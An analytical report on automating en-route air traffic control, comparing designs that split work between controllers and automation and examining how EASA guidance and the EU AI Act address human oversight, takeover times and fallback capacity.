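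Airline pilots are a closer comparison. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to have more of these problems.

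Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found less reassuring results for manual flying. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots get less of this practice because they make fewer landings.

A controller's work is almost entirely the kind of thinking that Casner's pilots had trouble with. Pilots also still handle take-offs and many landings themselves, whereas a controller on call might go months without separating any aircraft. The pilot studies may therefore underestimate controllers' loss of skill, although they cannot show by how much.

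### Practice in the simulator and on live traffic

Simulator training can expose controllers to situations they no longer meet in real work. An instructor can stop the automation with 30 aircraft in the sector, add a storm and repeat the exercise until the controller handles it well, without putting anyone at risk. But the controller expects trouble in a simulator session, unlike on a quiet shift. Bainbridge pointed out that instructors cannot simulate unforeseen faults, and recommended teaching general strategies as well as responses to particular failures.

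European licensing rules already require refresher training that covers emergencies. They also say controllers can go no more than 90 days without using their authorisation to work a particular set of sectors. Regulators would have to decide whether waiting on call counts as using it. If it does, a controller could stay licensed for years without separating an aircraft.

Scheduled manual work gives the controller regular practice with real traffic. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In the example sector, traffic would have to fall from 30 aircraft to 15 before the controller could take over. One manual hour in every eight would reduce average capacity by about 6%. Scheduling that hour at night would have almost no effect on traffic, but practising with five aircraft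 does not teach a controller to handle 15.

Letting an out-of-practice controller direct passenger flights poses some risk. The automation can reduce it by checking her instructions for conflicts, but then she gets no practice working without that help. The exercise is also easier than a real failure because its start is planned.

Controllers need both simulator practice and manual work. The simulator can safely reproduce a failure in heavy traffic, while manual work keeps their knowledge of the sector and its pilots up to date. Manual work also tests the human fallback before anyone needs it, and the FAA's severed backup line in New Jersey shows why such testing is worthwhile. If a provider records how many aircraft controllers can handle in these sessions, it can base the traffic cap on that number and lower the cap when the number falls.

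## Which ways of sharing the work keep the controller ready?

An hour of manual control each shift gives a controller practice, but she spends the rest of the shift watching or waiting. Several research groups propose leaving her part of the live work throughout the shift instead. When the automation needed help, she would already know some of the traffic and would have used her skills within the last few minutes.

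### Splitting the traffic by aircraft

Most automation in air traffic control takes over one task for every flight, such as searching for conflicts. The controller and the machine then share the work on each aircraft, and as the machine does more, the controller's job shrinks to checking its work. De Rooij studied a different split at Delft, in which automation fully handles some aircraft and a controller handles the rest.

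The idea comes from the Maastricht centre of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Its ARGOS project would give "basic" flights to automation, such as those crossing the area with little change of height, and leave complicated ones to people. In a later mode, which amounts to on-demand supervision, the automation would control every flight and alert a controller when it could not handle one. The controller could then take back only that flight, which would return the sector to the mixed arrangement. How well people work in a mixed sector therefore matters even to a provider that wants to automate every flight.

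Six Maastricht controllers tried such a sector in a simulator for 90 minutes each. They handled 104 flights, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at a time. They chose which flights to keep and which to give to the automation, and could change their minds at any point. The display showed a suggested division, which differed between controllers. The automation followed simple rules. It kept its own aircraft apart by changing their heights, but left the controller to resolve any mixed conflict, meaning one between an automated aircraft and one of hers.

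Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. Together, the controllers kept flights for only 23% of the flight time but issued 51% of the instructions. Often a controller took a flight, gave it a shortcut that the automation could not give, and handed it over within a minute. Many flights therefore had two controllers, which the design tries to avoid.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In a questionnaire after the run, the controllers generally reported that the automation had eased their workload. But the workload ratings they gave every three minutes during the run did not correlate significantly with the share of automated flights. The traffic was fairly light and nobody had to talk on the radio, so there may have been little workload to remove. The controllers were also still giving half the instructions.

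More worryingly, all six controllers said they paid less attention to automated flights, much as they would to flights they had already transferred to the next sector, although they knew they were still responsible for them. Only one mixed conflict reached the short-term alert, and it surprised the controller, who said the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft", blue being the colour of automated flights. Controllers who are free to delegate can also hand over so much that they are left mainly monitoring. Another controller automated nearly everything and, after about an hour, began rerouting flights by hand to test the automation, which De Rooij suspects was due to boredom.

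Counting the pairs of aircraft that could conflict shows why mixed conflicts are such a burden. A sector with 30 aircraft has 435 pairs. If automation controls 15 of the aircraft, it can monitor the 105 pairs among them. The controller has the 105 pairs among her own aircraft and, under the rule in this experiment, the 225 mixed pairs. She has handed over half the aircraft but still has about three-quarters of the pairs, and in most of those she has been following only one of the two aircraft.

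In his final experiment, de Rooij tried to remove this problem by choosing the flights more carefully. Fourteen controllers worked traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg under two divisions that they could not change. Each division gave automation about half the flights.

The simpler method divided flights by traffic flow. Automation handled flights that had to change height by less than 5,000 feet, along with arrivals at and departures from Amsterdam. Flights with no planned height change would have been even easier, but they made up only 14% of the sample and already needed hardly any controller work.

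The other method divided flights by how they interacted. A fast simulation projected each flight's path through the sector, looking eight minutes ahead, and picked out pairs that would come within 10 nautical miles of each other, twice the usual minimum separation. The method then assigned both aircraft in a pair to the same controller, human or machine, so that this controller could choose which one to turn if the two came into conflict.

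Controllers preferred the division by interaction, which also made flights slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that the automation must be able to give the same instructions as human controllers and follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise it steers its aircraft in ways controllers don't expect and creates new mixed conflicts. In a separate experiment, controllers largely agreed on which flights were simplest and which were most complicated, so one allocation rule might suit a whole centre.

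These results support dividing traffic by interaction rather than by flow. They are much weaker evidence on whether either division keeps a controller ready, because de Rooij left automation failures out of the research, so nobody had to take back 15 aircraft at once. A controller with 15 aircraft of her own would have the advantage of already working the sector, but in the earlier example she would also be at her limit before taking back any more.

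### The German digital controller

Finck's digital controller also splits traffic by aircraft, and would begin by handling level flights that have no conflicts. Unlike in the Delft experiments, the human controller would see every decision the system makes. This should give her a better picture of the automated flights, but she would have more to monitor.

Finck and colleagues have also studied who should resolve a conflict between aircraft under different controllers in flight-centric control, where one person follows a flight across many sectors. According to de Rooij, their algorithm works out which of the two aircraft would need the smaller change of path. That aircraft's controller then resolves the conflict while the other controller watches.

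The rule is clear and avoids discussion, but it suits two people better than a person and a machine. Suppose the smaller change is for the human's aircraft, but she has just promised it a climb because of turbulence. A colleague could hear about that over the telephone and turn the other flight instead. Software would need that information in a form it can use. If mixed conflicts always went to the machine, the human and the automation might keep reacting to each other's corrections, according to de Rooij. For example, if the controller turned her aircraft left just as the machine turned its own to make room on that side, both would have to start again.

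Finck's paper is a roadmap, so it sets out stages of development and offers no measurements of how people perform at each of them.

### Matching the help to the controller's workload

The divisions of work described so far depend on the traffic. Adaptive automation also takes the controller's condition into account and changes the division by itself. In adaptable automation, the controller decides on the change. Adaptable automation is simpler to build, but deciding what to delegate adds work when the controller is already busy.

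CODA, a European project that ran from 2023 to 2026, combined both kinds. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three modes. In the manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In the next, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval. In the strongest, it starts taking over the task, tells the controller and gives her a short time to veto.

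The system chooses the mode based on three indices: the traffic, the number of routine tasks waiting and the controller's mental state. It rates each index low, medium or high, once for the present and once for the near future. For each index, it converts the two ratings to numbers from 1 to 3 and takes their weighted average. The highest of the three averages determines the mode.

Suppose, using invented weights and thresholds, that the present and the forecast count equally, and that the assistant offers help at a score of 2 and starts to help at 2.5. If traffic is medium now but about to become high, the score is 2.5, and the assistant may begin to take over tasks. The assistant changes mode only after the score has stayed above the threshold for a minimum time. The thresholds for stepping back are lower, so that a small fluctuation doesn't switch the assistant on and off.

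The mental-state index comes from sensors that can record the electrical activity of the brain (EEG), the heartbeat, eye movements and the skin's electrical conductance. Models convert these signals into estimates of workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, but the signals have other causes too. A controller's heart may beat faster because traffic is building up or because she has just climbed the stairs. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree about how some mental states affect the body, and that some effects appear only after a delay. If confidence in the estimate is low, the system may not use the strongest mode.

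The assistant could leave a controller who is drowsy from lack of work with even less to do. A high mental-state score means that she needs support, and drowsiness can raise that score. By the published formula, a high score alone is enough to make the assistant offer help, although an accompanying table pairs it with high traffic or a heavy task load. A controller who is drowsy because nothing is happening probably needs some of her aircraft back. The project's rules allow automation to decrease as well as increase, so designers could add this case, but they would have to distinguish boredom from exhaustion.

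In the paper's design, the assistant may take only small tasks, such as a change of transponder code, a standard arrival route or the preparation of a handover. The controller always handles separation, and the assistant may not take tasks for any flight in a suspected conflict. This design protects her picture of the traffic better than any other design here that acts by itself, but these restrictions also limit how much work it can remove.

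### What CODA's trial found

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a simulation in Madrid in March 2025, in which four controllers tried a prototype AI assistant that could take over whole flights. The team chose to transfer whole flights because of technical constraints. In one setting the controller had to approve each transfer, and in the other the system assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle marked the flights that the AI was handling. The traffic scenarios were a gradual rise, a gradual fall and two sudden peaks.

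| What the team looked at | Result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts at traffic peaks | Fewer |
| Flight efficiency | Slightly better |
| Traffic handled | No measurable change |
| Cost | No measurable improvement |

Bonelli attributes the workload result partly to the time controllers needed to learn the system and partly to their need to monitor the flights the AI was managing. Practice would remove the first cause, but the monitoring is part of the design and will remain as long as controllers are responsible for those flights. The project team still expects the system to raise capacity, but the trial did not show an increase.

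The improvements in vigilance and awareness are encouraging because monitoring tends to weaken both. But only four people took part, and the presentation gives the direction of each effect without its size. The trial also divided the work differently from the 2026 paper, so it doesn't test that paper's safeguards.

The sensors measured current mental states better than the models predicted future ones. The team judged that EEG measured all the states reliably in real time. Predictions of workload and fatigue agreed reasonably well with expectations, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. Vigilance matters most on a quiet shift, and a system that can't predict a decline in vigilance can only respond once the controller is no longer fully attentive.

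An earlier experiment, described by De Rooij, had a similar weakness. Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019) used EEG and eye tracking to adjust the level of automation every five minutes. Professional controllers performed better and were more satisfied, but the automation had only two levels, so it often did too much or too little.

### Assistants with smaller jobs

*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish project that asked controllers what they would hand over before it built anything elaborate. Two controllers tried an assistant called DEMA in a simulator, and the project then held a workshop with a few more experts.

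The controllers thought the assistant could workably coordinate an aircraft's route along the sector boundary. They objected to its request to manage one flight and resolve that flight's conflicts with three others. The pilot of any of those three might ask for a new route a minute later, and the controllers did not know how the assistant would react. They also feared losing their skills if it handled most situations and returned only the difficult ones, an objection Bainbridge raised long ago.

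During the workshop, the controllers designed a task for the assistant. An aircraft flying from Norway to Poland has to go around a restricted area, and it can take up to 30 minutes for a direct route to open up. At present, a controller has to keep checking whether it has. The assistant would do this for her and report when the route was clear of the area. The controllers trusted the software to find restricted areas but not conflicts, so she would then check for other traffic herself, which would take about ten seconds.

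This is on-demand supervision of a single, harmless task. The machine handles the long periods of monitoring, which people do poorly, and alerts the controller when there is a decision to make that can wait. If the alert comes late, the flight burns more fuel but nobody is in danger. The task is also far too small to change how many controllers a centre needs. The study did not measure performance and had very few participants, so it is better evidence of what experienced controllers object to than of what would work.

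Another way to keep the controller involved is to leave every decision to her and improve the advice she gets. The European project MAHALO tested whether controllers accept advice on conflicts more readily when it resembles their own solutions or when the display explains it. Neither change consistently increased acceptance. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of readiness, since a controller may check a suggestion less carefully when it looks like her own idea. Personal tuning also causes trouble at shift changes, since De Rooij points out that a division of flights based on each controller's preferences would change whenever a colleague took over.

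### Who has this aircraft?

Today, controllers hand over a flight only near a sector boundary. In all of these designs except pure advice, flights or tasks can move between human and machine anywhere in the sector. A controller may therefore think the automation is handling an aircraft that she is meant to handle, or the other way round. She may also receive work when she is least able to take it on.

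De Rooij notes that pilots have had this problem with autopilots that have many modes. The Delft controllers seem to have coped better. After 90 minutes, all six could estimate the share of flight time they had delegated, each to within eight percentage points of the actual median. The controller who met the mixed conflict did not notice it, but that is a different failure, which a clearer label would not prevent.

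Designers usually answer the objection by making ownership visible on the screen, with colours, circles or columns. Veyrié and colleagues show each task on a card that moves between the controller's side and the assistant's, and the controllers they consulted asked for a symbol beside any value that the assistant had changed. Marking ownership may even make matters worse, because the marks also show the controller which aircraft she can ignore, as the Delft controllers did with the blue ones. A better display would fade the automated flights that stay clear of hers and highlight the few that will come near her own.

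A fixed rule also reduces confusion. If each flight has the same controller from entry to exit, as in de Rooij's final experiment, nobody has to keep track of handovers. The simplest fixed rule would give automation one area and the human another, but three of the six controllers in the first experiment rejected it outright and wanted the choice to depend on the traffic. Fixed rules also can't adapt when a flight's situation changes. An easy overflight that meets a line of storms stays with the automation until it alerts the controller, who must then take over an aircraft she has not been following.

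Controllers insist on being asked for consent, but this works only if they have time to respond. CODA's designers first allowed five seconds for a veto. Two experienced controllers told them that this was much too short, and that ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. The controllers also wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, and to be able to take a task back until the assistant had begun it. In the Swedish prototype, every question to the controller had a timer, and the assistant took a default action if the controller did not answer in time. Both designs treat silence as agreement, which is a reasonable way to save effort when the controller is at the screen but leaves the decision to the machine when the controller is away.

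Requiring a minimum time between changes keeps a system from passing work back and forth, but it also delays help. If demand has to stay high for two minutes before the assistant steps in, the controller handles the first two minutes of a sudden peak alone.

### Transfers at the worst moment

In normal operation, adaptive automation takes tasks from the controller as traffic builds up and returns them when the sector is quiet. This is safer and easier on the controller than automation that hands work back when conditions get difficult.

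CODA's strongest mode requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. If a sensor comes loose, the assistant drops to a lower mode and must ask for approval before taking more tasks, or it may return to fully manual operation. This caution makes sense because the system should not act on unreliable data. But controllers move about most when they are busy, so the signal could fail at a traffic peak and add to their work. This is a nuisance while the assistant handles only minor tasks. If it held whole flights, as in the Madrid trial, designers would need a rule that let it keep the flights it already had.

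A complete failure is more serious, because adaptive automation handles the most aircraft when traffic is heaviest. The controller in the earlier example can manage 15 aircraft. In a quiet hour the automation handles 3 of the 12 aircraft in her sector, so she can take over those 3 if it fails and stay within her limit. At the peak it handles 15 of 30, and a failure would leave her with twice as many aircraft as she can manage, including the 15 she has been watching least closely.

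SESAR JU, which funds the project, also lists splitting the sector among the changes the assistant might request. That would bring in a second controller and raise fallback capacity before the peak. But the second controller would have to be available and would start without a picture of the traffic.

### How the designs compare

None of these studies tested the designs against one another, so the table's entries on watching, the controller's picture of the traffic, and staffing are judgements based on how each design works.

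| Design | Time spent only watching | Picture of the traffic at takeover | Staff saved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand supervision | Little, because she does other work | None before the call | Most, if one person covers several sectors | Simulations with controllers already at their screens |
| Split by aircraft (Delft and Maastricht) | Some, between her own flights | Good for her flights, poor for the others | Some at busy times, if workload really falls | Simulations with 6 and 14 controllers, without failures |
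| German digital controller | More, because she sees every machine decision | Good for her flights, fair for the others | Some at busy times | A roadmap |
| CODA, whole flights | Varies with demand | Poorest at peaks, when automation holds most | None shown so far | One simulation with 4 controllers |
| CODA, minor tasks only | Little | Good for all flights | Little | Design workshops |
| Swedish assistant | Little | Good for all flights | Little | A workshop and a trial by 2 controllers |
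| Matched or explained advice (MAHALO) | Little | Good, if she checks the advice | Little | Simulations, with no consistent gain in acceptance |

The designs that keep the controller most aware of the traffic save the fewest staff, because they require her to be at the screen and working. Designs that split the traffic between the controller and the automation might save some staff. If each controller can manage 15 aircraft, 50 aircraft need four controllers. With half the flights automated, two could handle the other 25. But this assumes that automated flights take none of the controllers' attention. In the first Delft experiment, controllers felt that the automation helped, but their workload ratings did not reliably fall as its share of the flights rose, and the Madrid trial found no significant change in workload. If two automated flights took as much attention as one that a controller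 handled herself, the workload would be equivalent to 37 or 38 aircraft, and the provider would need three controllers. After a failure, three controllers could manage 45 of the 50 aircraft, whereas two could manage only 30.

Splitting the traffic between the controller and the automation is an alternative to on-demand supervision in busy sectors, where it gives the controller real work. It does little for quiet sectors, because four aircraft at night are too few to share with a machine and still leave a person a worthwhile job. But quiet hours are when a provider would most like to have nobody watching.

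Among the designs that could save staff, a split by interaction seems most likely to keep the controller ready, because she works real traffic throughout and few of the automated aircraft should come near hers. To test this, researchers would have to stop the automation without warning during a run and measure how long she takes to get every aircraft safely separated, timing her own flights and the automated ones separately. If she is quick with her own flights but as slow with the others as a controller who has just been called in, the split has preserved her skills but hasn't kept her aware enough of the automated traffic to take it over.

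## What do human–AI teaming rules require of such a design?

When a controller works some of the aircraft and automation works the rest, they form what European regulators call a human–AI team. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, contains human-factors objectives for AI systems that work with people and objectives for explaining what the system does. EASA wrote the teaming objectives for Level 2, where the user oversees everything and can override any action. An on-call controller oversees very little between calls, so an on-demand sector can meet some of these objectives only after a call, and others hardly at all.

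### Guidance, proposals and law

European rules do not yet contain human-factors requirements for the design of air traffic control equipment, although such requirements have existed for years for the flight decks of large aeroplanes. Regulation 2017/373 requires air traffic control providers to assess the safety of any change, including its effect on people and procedures, but EASA points out that this assessment need not take a human-factors perspective. A provider must therefore show that an on-demand sector is safe, but no rule specifies how the call or the handover should work.

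The concept paper is not binding, so it does not fill this gap. EASA uses such papers to tell applicants early what it may expect, and it can refer to the papers in individual approval projects.

Binding rules are to follow from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it makes rules on AI used as a safety component. The Commission therefore has some freedom in adapting them to air traffic control.

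On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this first proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. The regulations EASA lists for this work include those on air traffic management and controllers' licences, so the second proposal could settle whether waiting on call is enough to keep a licence valid. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

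EASA's formal proposal so far does not cover on-demand supervision, which is Level 3A. Issue 2 would probably exclude it too, because EASA will at first accept machine learning only in software below the two most demanding of the four assurance levels for air traffic management. The more harm a failure could do, the higher the level and the more rigorously a developer has to check the software. Software that separates airliners while nobody watches would probably need one of the top two levels. EASA also told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposal does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in operation.

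Some of the agents tested so far may also fall outside Issue 2 because it covers only machine learning. Project Bluebird's Hawk follows rules that people wrote, and its Falcon searches for good flight paths without learning from data. But a controller called in by Hawk would face the same takeover as one called in by a neural network, so the requirements for the call and the handover should apply to any automation that separates aircraft, whatever technique it uses.

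EASA's expected dates are also later than those in the European ATM Master Plan. In 2024, EASA was aiming for Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. The Master Plan includes on-demand control for some phases of flight by 2045. The two timelines are consistent only if EASA's post-2050 date refers to systems with no human to call on.

### Cooperation and collaboration

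EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps a person reach her own goal, follows a division of tasks fixed in advance, and reports what it has decided or done. In collaboration, the person and the system work toward a common goal, share their understanding of the situation, and can change the plan and the division of tasks as they go.

Suppose a storm is moving across a sector. In a cooperative design, the controller decides to route traffic north of it, and the automation resolves conflicts within that stream and reports each turn. In a collaborative design, the automation might warn that the northern route will be full in 20 minutes and suggest sending some flights south. The controller could answer that the southern sector's controllers have just refused extra traffic, and the automation would look for another plan.

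EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of cooperation. At Level 3A, by contrast, it expects the user to override the system only when needed, without permanent oversight, as when one person on the ground manages several drones. The Master Plan is less clear because it doesn't specify how closely a "safeguarder" watches the traffic. By EASA's description, a controller who does other work between calls is not in a Level 2 team, even if the provider calls it one.

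Once the system calls the controller, however, she needs most of what EASA expects of human–AI collaboration. Within a few minutes, she and the automation have to compare their assessments of the traffic, agree on a solution and decide who handles which flights. A collaborative team at Level 2B would have been doing this throughout the shift.

### A shared picture of the traffic

EASA wants the system to build its own representation of the situation, strengthen the user's awareness and support shared awareness between the two. The representation should include the state of the user. In an on-demand sector, the system would need data on whether the controller is at the screen, what else she is doing and which aircraft she has already checked to determine how much to include in the call.

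The developer should also show in trials that the system's representation matches the user's awareness. The two cannot match before a call, because a controller who has not yet been called has no picture of the sector. But the developer could measure how long controllers take to build one, which is the step most likely to decide whether a takeover lasts one minute or several. It could call controllers away from other work, stop the exercise after 30, 60 or 120 seconds, and ask them for the heights and latest clearances of the aircraft nearest the conflict.

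EASA's guidance says the system should change its picture of the situation when the user asks, which suits a controller who has been watching better than one who has just arrived. A controller who has followed the traffic may have information the automation lacks, such as a crew's request to avoid a storm. But a newly called controller may see an aircraft level at 33,000 feet and tell the system that the aircraft is staying there, although the automation cleared it to 35,000 feet half a minute earlier. If the system accepts the correction, it may stop checking the climb for conflicts. It should instead show her the clearance and the pilot's reply, and let her decide whether they are still valid.

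### Explanations when they are useful

EASA expects explanations to be clear, relevant and valid, with the right amount of detail at the right time. The more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action. A turn to avoid a conflict eight minutes away is tactical, so a controller who monitors continuously should see the reason before the automation sends the instruction. In an on-demand sector, nobody is there to read it, so the system has to save the information and pass on whatever still matters when it calls a controller.

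The controller then has very little time to read. EASA advises developers to keep explanations concise in urgent situations, and sees no benefit in giving them in real time when the situation is time-critical. After a short-term conflict alert, a controller has at most 45 seconds before she must give an instruction. At 240 words a minute, she would spend a third of that time reading a 60-word explanation.

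The newly called controller still needs some explanation, because she doesn't know what the automation has already done. She first needs to know which aircraft are in conflict, what clearances they have and which altitudes are free. The automation's reasons for choosing one turn over another can usually wait until the aircraft are safe. But if the automation called her because the data are in doubt, for example because two position reports disagree, she has to know that before she relies on them.

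EASA also counts what users learn in training as a kind of explanation, because it helps them interpret the system's behaviour later. This works less well for a controller on call. With the values invented earlier, a situation would really need her about once every 15 months, so she would have few chances to check what she learned against the system's behaviour.

### Dividing the work and checking it

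At Level 2B, EASA says the system should be able to change the division of tasks and accept changes from the user. Both the user and the system have to stay "in the loop of decisions" and know how much the other knows. On-demand supervision cannot meet this condition between calls to the controller. During a takeover, the provider can come closer to meeting it by letting the controller take one aircraft or a small group while the automation keeps the rest. The display would then have to mark which flights the controller has taken, and the automation would have to stop sending those flights instructions.

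EASA's objective is for the system to ask the user for a cross-check where procedures require somebody to validate a decision. EASA bases this on the rule that a second person confirms certain decisions in cockpits and control rooms. Suppose ten automated sectors have five conflicts an hour each. If every solution needed approval, the people on call would get 50 requests an hour, or one every 72 seconds on average, and would have little time for other work. An on-demand provider would therefore have to write procedures under which most separation decisions need no human approval. This would formally meet the objective, which applies only to decisions that need validation, but most separation decisions would no longer get a second check.

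EASA's guidance on teamwork errors partly closes this loophole. When a system replaces a person, the revised procedures should be at least as effective as two people working together. A busy European sector has two controllers, and on-demand supervision would take both away from routine work. An independent program that checks each instruction could replace some of the checking they do of each other's work, but the provider would have to show that it catches the errors the second controller used to catch.

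After a takeover, the system can monitor the controller. EASA wants it to recognise poor decisions by the user under time pressure, warn her and suggest something better. By comparing the controller's planned instruction with every nearby flight before she transmits it, the system could prevent the kind of hurried error made at Überlingen. But its help may be least reliable when she needs it. If the automation called her because storms had taken the traffic outside its operational design domain, any advice it gives about that traffic is also outside the domain. After a complete failure, it may give no advice.

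### Getting the controller's attention

Sixteen of the objectives concern communication by speech, gesture or a mixture of channels. They cover details such as taking turns in conversation and recognising a left-handed gesture, which matter little to a controller who has two minutes to separate two aircraft. Other objectives apply directly to the call.

The system should not interrupt the user's other communications, although EASA accepts that an urgent message may break in. It should also choose an available channel. A controller handling another sector may be listening to pilots, so a spoken alert could drown out part of a readback, but she would miss a flashing symbol if she were away from the screen. An on-call design needs a signal that reaches her in either case. At Überlingen, nobody heard the audible alert that sounded 32 seconds before the collision.

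EASA also wants the system to detect when the user has misunderstood a spoken message from what she does next. Pressing a button to accept a call shows only that she noticed it. If she then selects the wrong aircraft, the system should repeat which two are in conflict. EASA's communication objectives do not cover unanswered calls. That gap is tolerable at Level 2, where the user is present by definition. At Level 3A, the system needs a second person to call and a safe way to hold the traffic until someone responds.

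### Human errors and machine failures

EASA expects AI to change the mistakes people make. Users may rely on a dependable system without understanding its limits, or forget to look at information because they assume the AI is dealing with it. They may also leave a task undone because they wrongly believe the machine is responsible for it. During a takeover, for example, a controller may assume the automation is still handing flights to the next sector after it has stopped. EASA wants designs that prevent such errors where possible, tolerate the rest, and help the user notice and correct them.

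The objectives on failure are more ambitious. The system should diagnose the failure, inform the user how it affects the service and propose a solution. In complex abnormal situations at Level 2B, it should be able to detect whether it has stopped, is running but giving inappropriate output, or is using bad information. EASA's example is a system that clears aircraft by voice and detects that its transmitter has failed.

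If automation could always make these distinctions, there would be no silent failures. A dead transmitter is fairly easy to detect, but wrong height data are not. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be good enough for some of its objectives. A provider that claims to meet this objective should therefore state which failures the system can diagnose and how often it misses them.

Even a correct diagnosis may not help. EASA suggests that withdrawing the AI service may be the right response to an abnormal situation, if the system warns the user of the consequences. In the earlier example of 30 aircraft and a controller who could manage 15, the system could diagnose its failure at once, recommend manual control and accurately report how many aircraft now need a controller. It would then have done much of what EASA asks, but the controller would still have more traffic than she could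 safely handle.

### What the 2026 proposal adds

Issue 2 leaves Level 3 to a later document. EASA (2026) released that document, Proposed Issue 3, for ten weeks of comment ending on 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3, where the user may be present remotely or not at all. In September, EASA still described it as a proposed issue.

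An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the opening chapters in more detail, but it is a secondary account and its wording may not match what EASA would require. According to the post, EASA distinguishes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts her, which is almost exactly on-demand supervision. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person.

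Remote oversight gives no protection against silent failures. Delegated oversight could catch some of them, to the extent that the overseeing system is truly independent. The two would work better together, with an independent system monitoring every sector and calling a person when its output conflicts with the automation's.

The blog also describes a credit for net safety benefit, which would let a developer meet an assurance requirement one level lower than usual if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This would be a notable change from Issue 2, in which EASA ruled out any reduction for machine-learning components until it had more experience. A special EASA board would decide whether to grant the credit, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. A failure to separate airliners can end in a mid-air collision, so on-demand control might not qualify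 for the credit for separation, where it would matter most.

The idea has some merit, because a strict approval process can keep a safer system out of service. But the result depends on what the regulator compares the system with. A provider could choose an overloaded sector and claim a large benefit that would vanish against a sector with lighter traffic, as in the earlier invented example. The reasoning may also be circular, because the estimated benefit assumes that the software works as intended, which the assurance process is supposed to establish.

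### Human oversight under the AI Act

According to the blog, EASA intends both kinds of oversight to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Under that article, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

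Article 14 does not expressly require constant human monitoring, so a provider could argue that an on-call controller with good alerts is enough. The counterargument is that the article requires systems to be "effectively" overseen, and a controller who is not looking at the traffic cannot notice an anomaly that the system has missed, even if she has the authority to override it. Delegated oversight is harder to defend on the wording alone, because the article calls for oversight by natural persons. EASA has more flexibility than a developer directly bound by the Act, since Article 108 only requires aviation rules to take Article 14 into account.

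Article 14 also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". A factory robot can stop where it is, but switching off the automation in a sector leaves 30 aircraft in flight. A safe state would require clearances that keep them apart for long enough, a backup that separates them, or few enough aircraft for the controller to manage.

### The missing numbers

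The safety of on-demand supervision depends on how long a person needs to take over, how often the system calls them (or fails to call), and how much traffic they can take back. EASA's human-factors objectives address all of these to some extent but set no figures for them.

| Quantity | What the objectives in Issue 2 ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Timely information about unsafe conditions, and explanations that suit the urgency | How many seconds the controller gets, and what share of takeovers must succeed |
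| Call rate | Monitoring of the system's inputs, outputs and confidence, with procedures for the user's response | How many real needs the system may miss, and how many calls may be false |
| Fallback capacity | A diagnosis, the likely consequences and a proposed solution | How many aircraft may be in the sector when the automation fails |

With the invented takeover times used earlier, a warning of 2 minutes would be long enough for 5% of takeovers, and a warning of 5 minutes 15 seconds would be long enough for 99%. A provider could call either warning timely. Issue 2 also announces objectives on workload management but has no section on it, although workload can rise sharply during a takeover.

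There are good reasons not to set a single takeover time limit for all of Europe. A quiet oceanic sector may allow far more time than a crowded one over Belgium, and a figure based on today's thin evidence could soon prove wrong. Regulators often let a provider choose its own limits and then check its argument for them. That can work here too, but inspectors can't measure the word "timely" on its own, so the provider must have to declare its slowest acceptable takeover, its missed-call rate and its traffic cap, and prove each one with controllers called away from other work.

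In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Barry Kirwan sets out a more detailed set of 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness for AI. He applied them to two prototypes, one for a cockpit and one for a control tower. These early trials suggest that design teams can use such a list, but neither prototype was designed for an en-route sector with an absent controller.

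EASA comes closest to the right test by suggesting that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough by itself. To answer the question convincingly, a provider would need takeover times and traffic limits from realistic trials.

### Who is responsible after an accident?

EASA holds that the user remains accountable for the operation at Level 2 because she has full oversight. At Level 3, it expects the transfer of authority to affect accountability but leaves the consequences to later guidance. The question was still open in September 2026, when EASA listed responsibility under advanced automation among the points authorities should raise with applicants.

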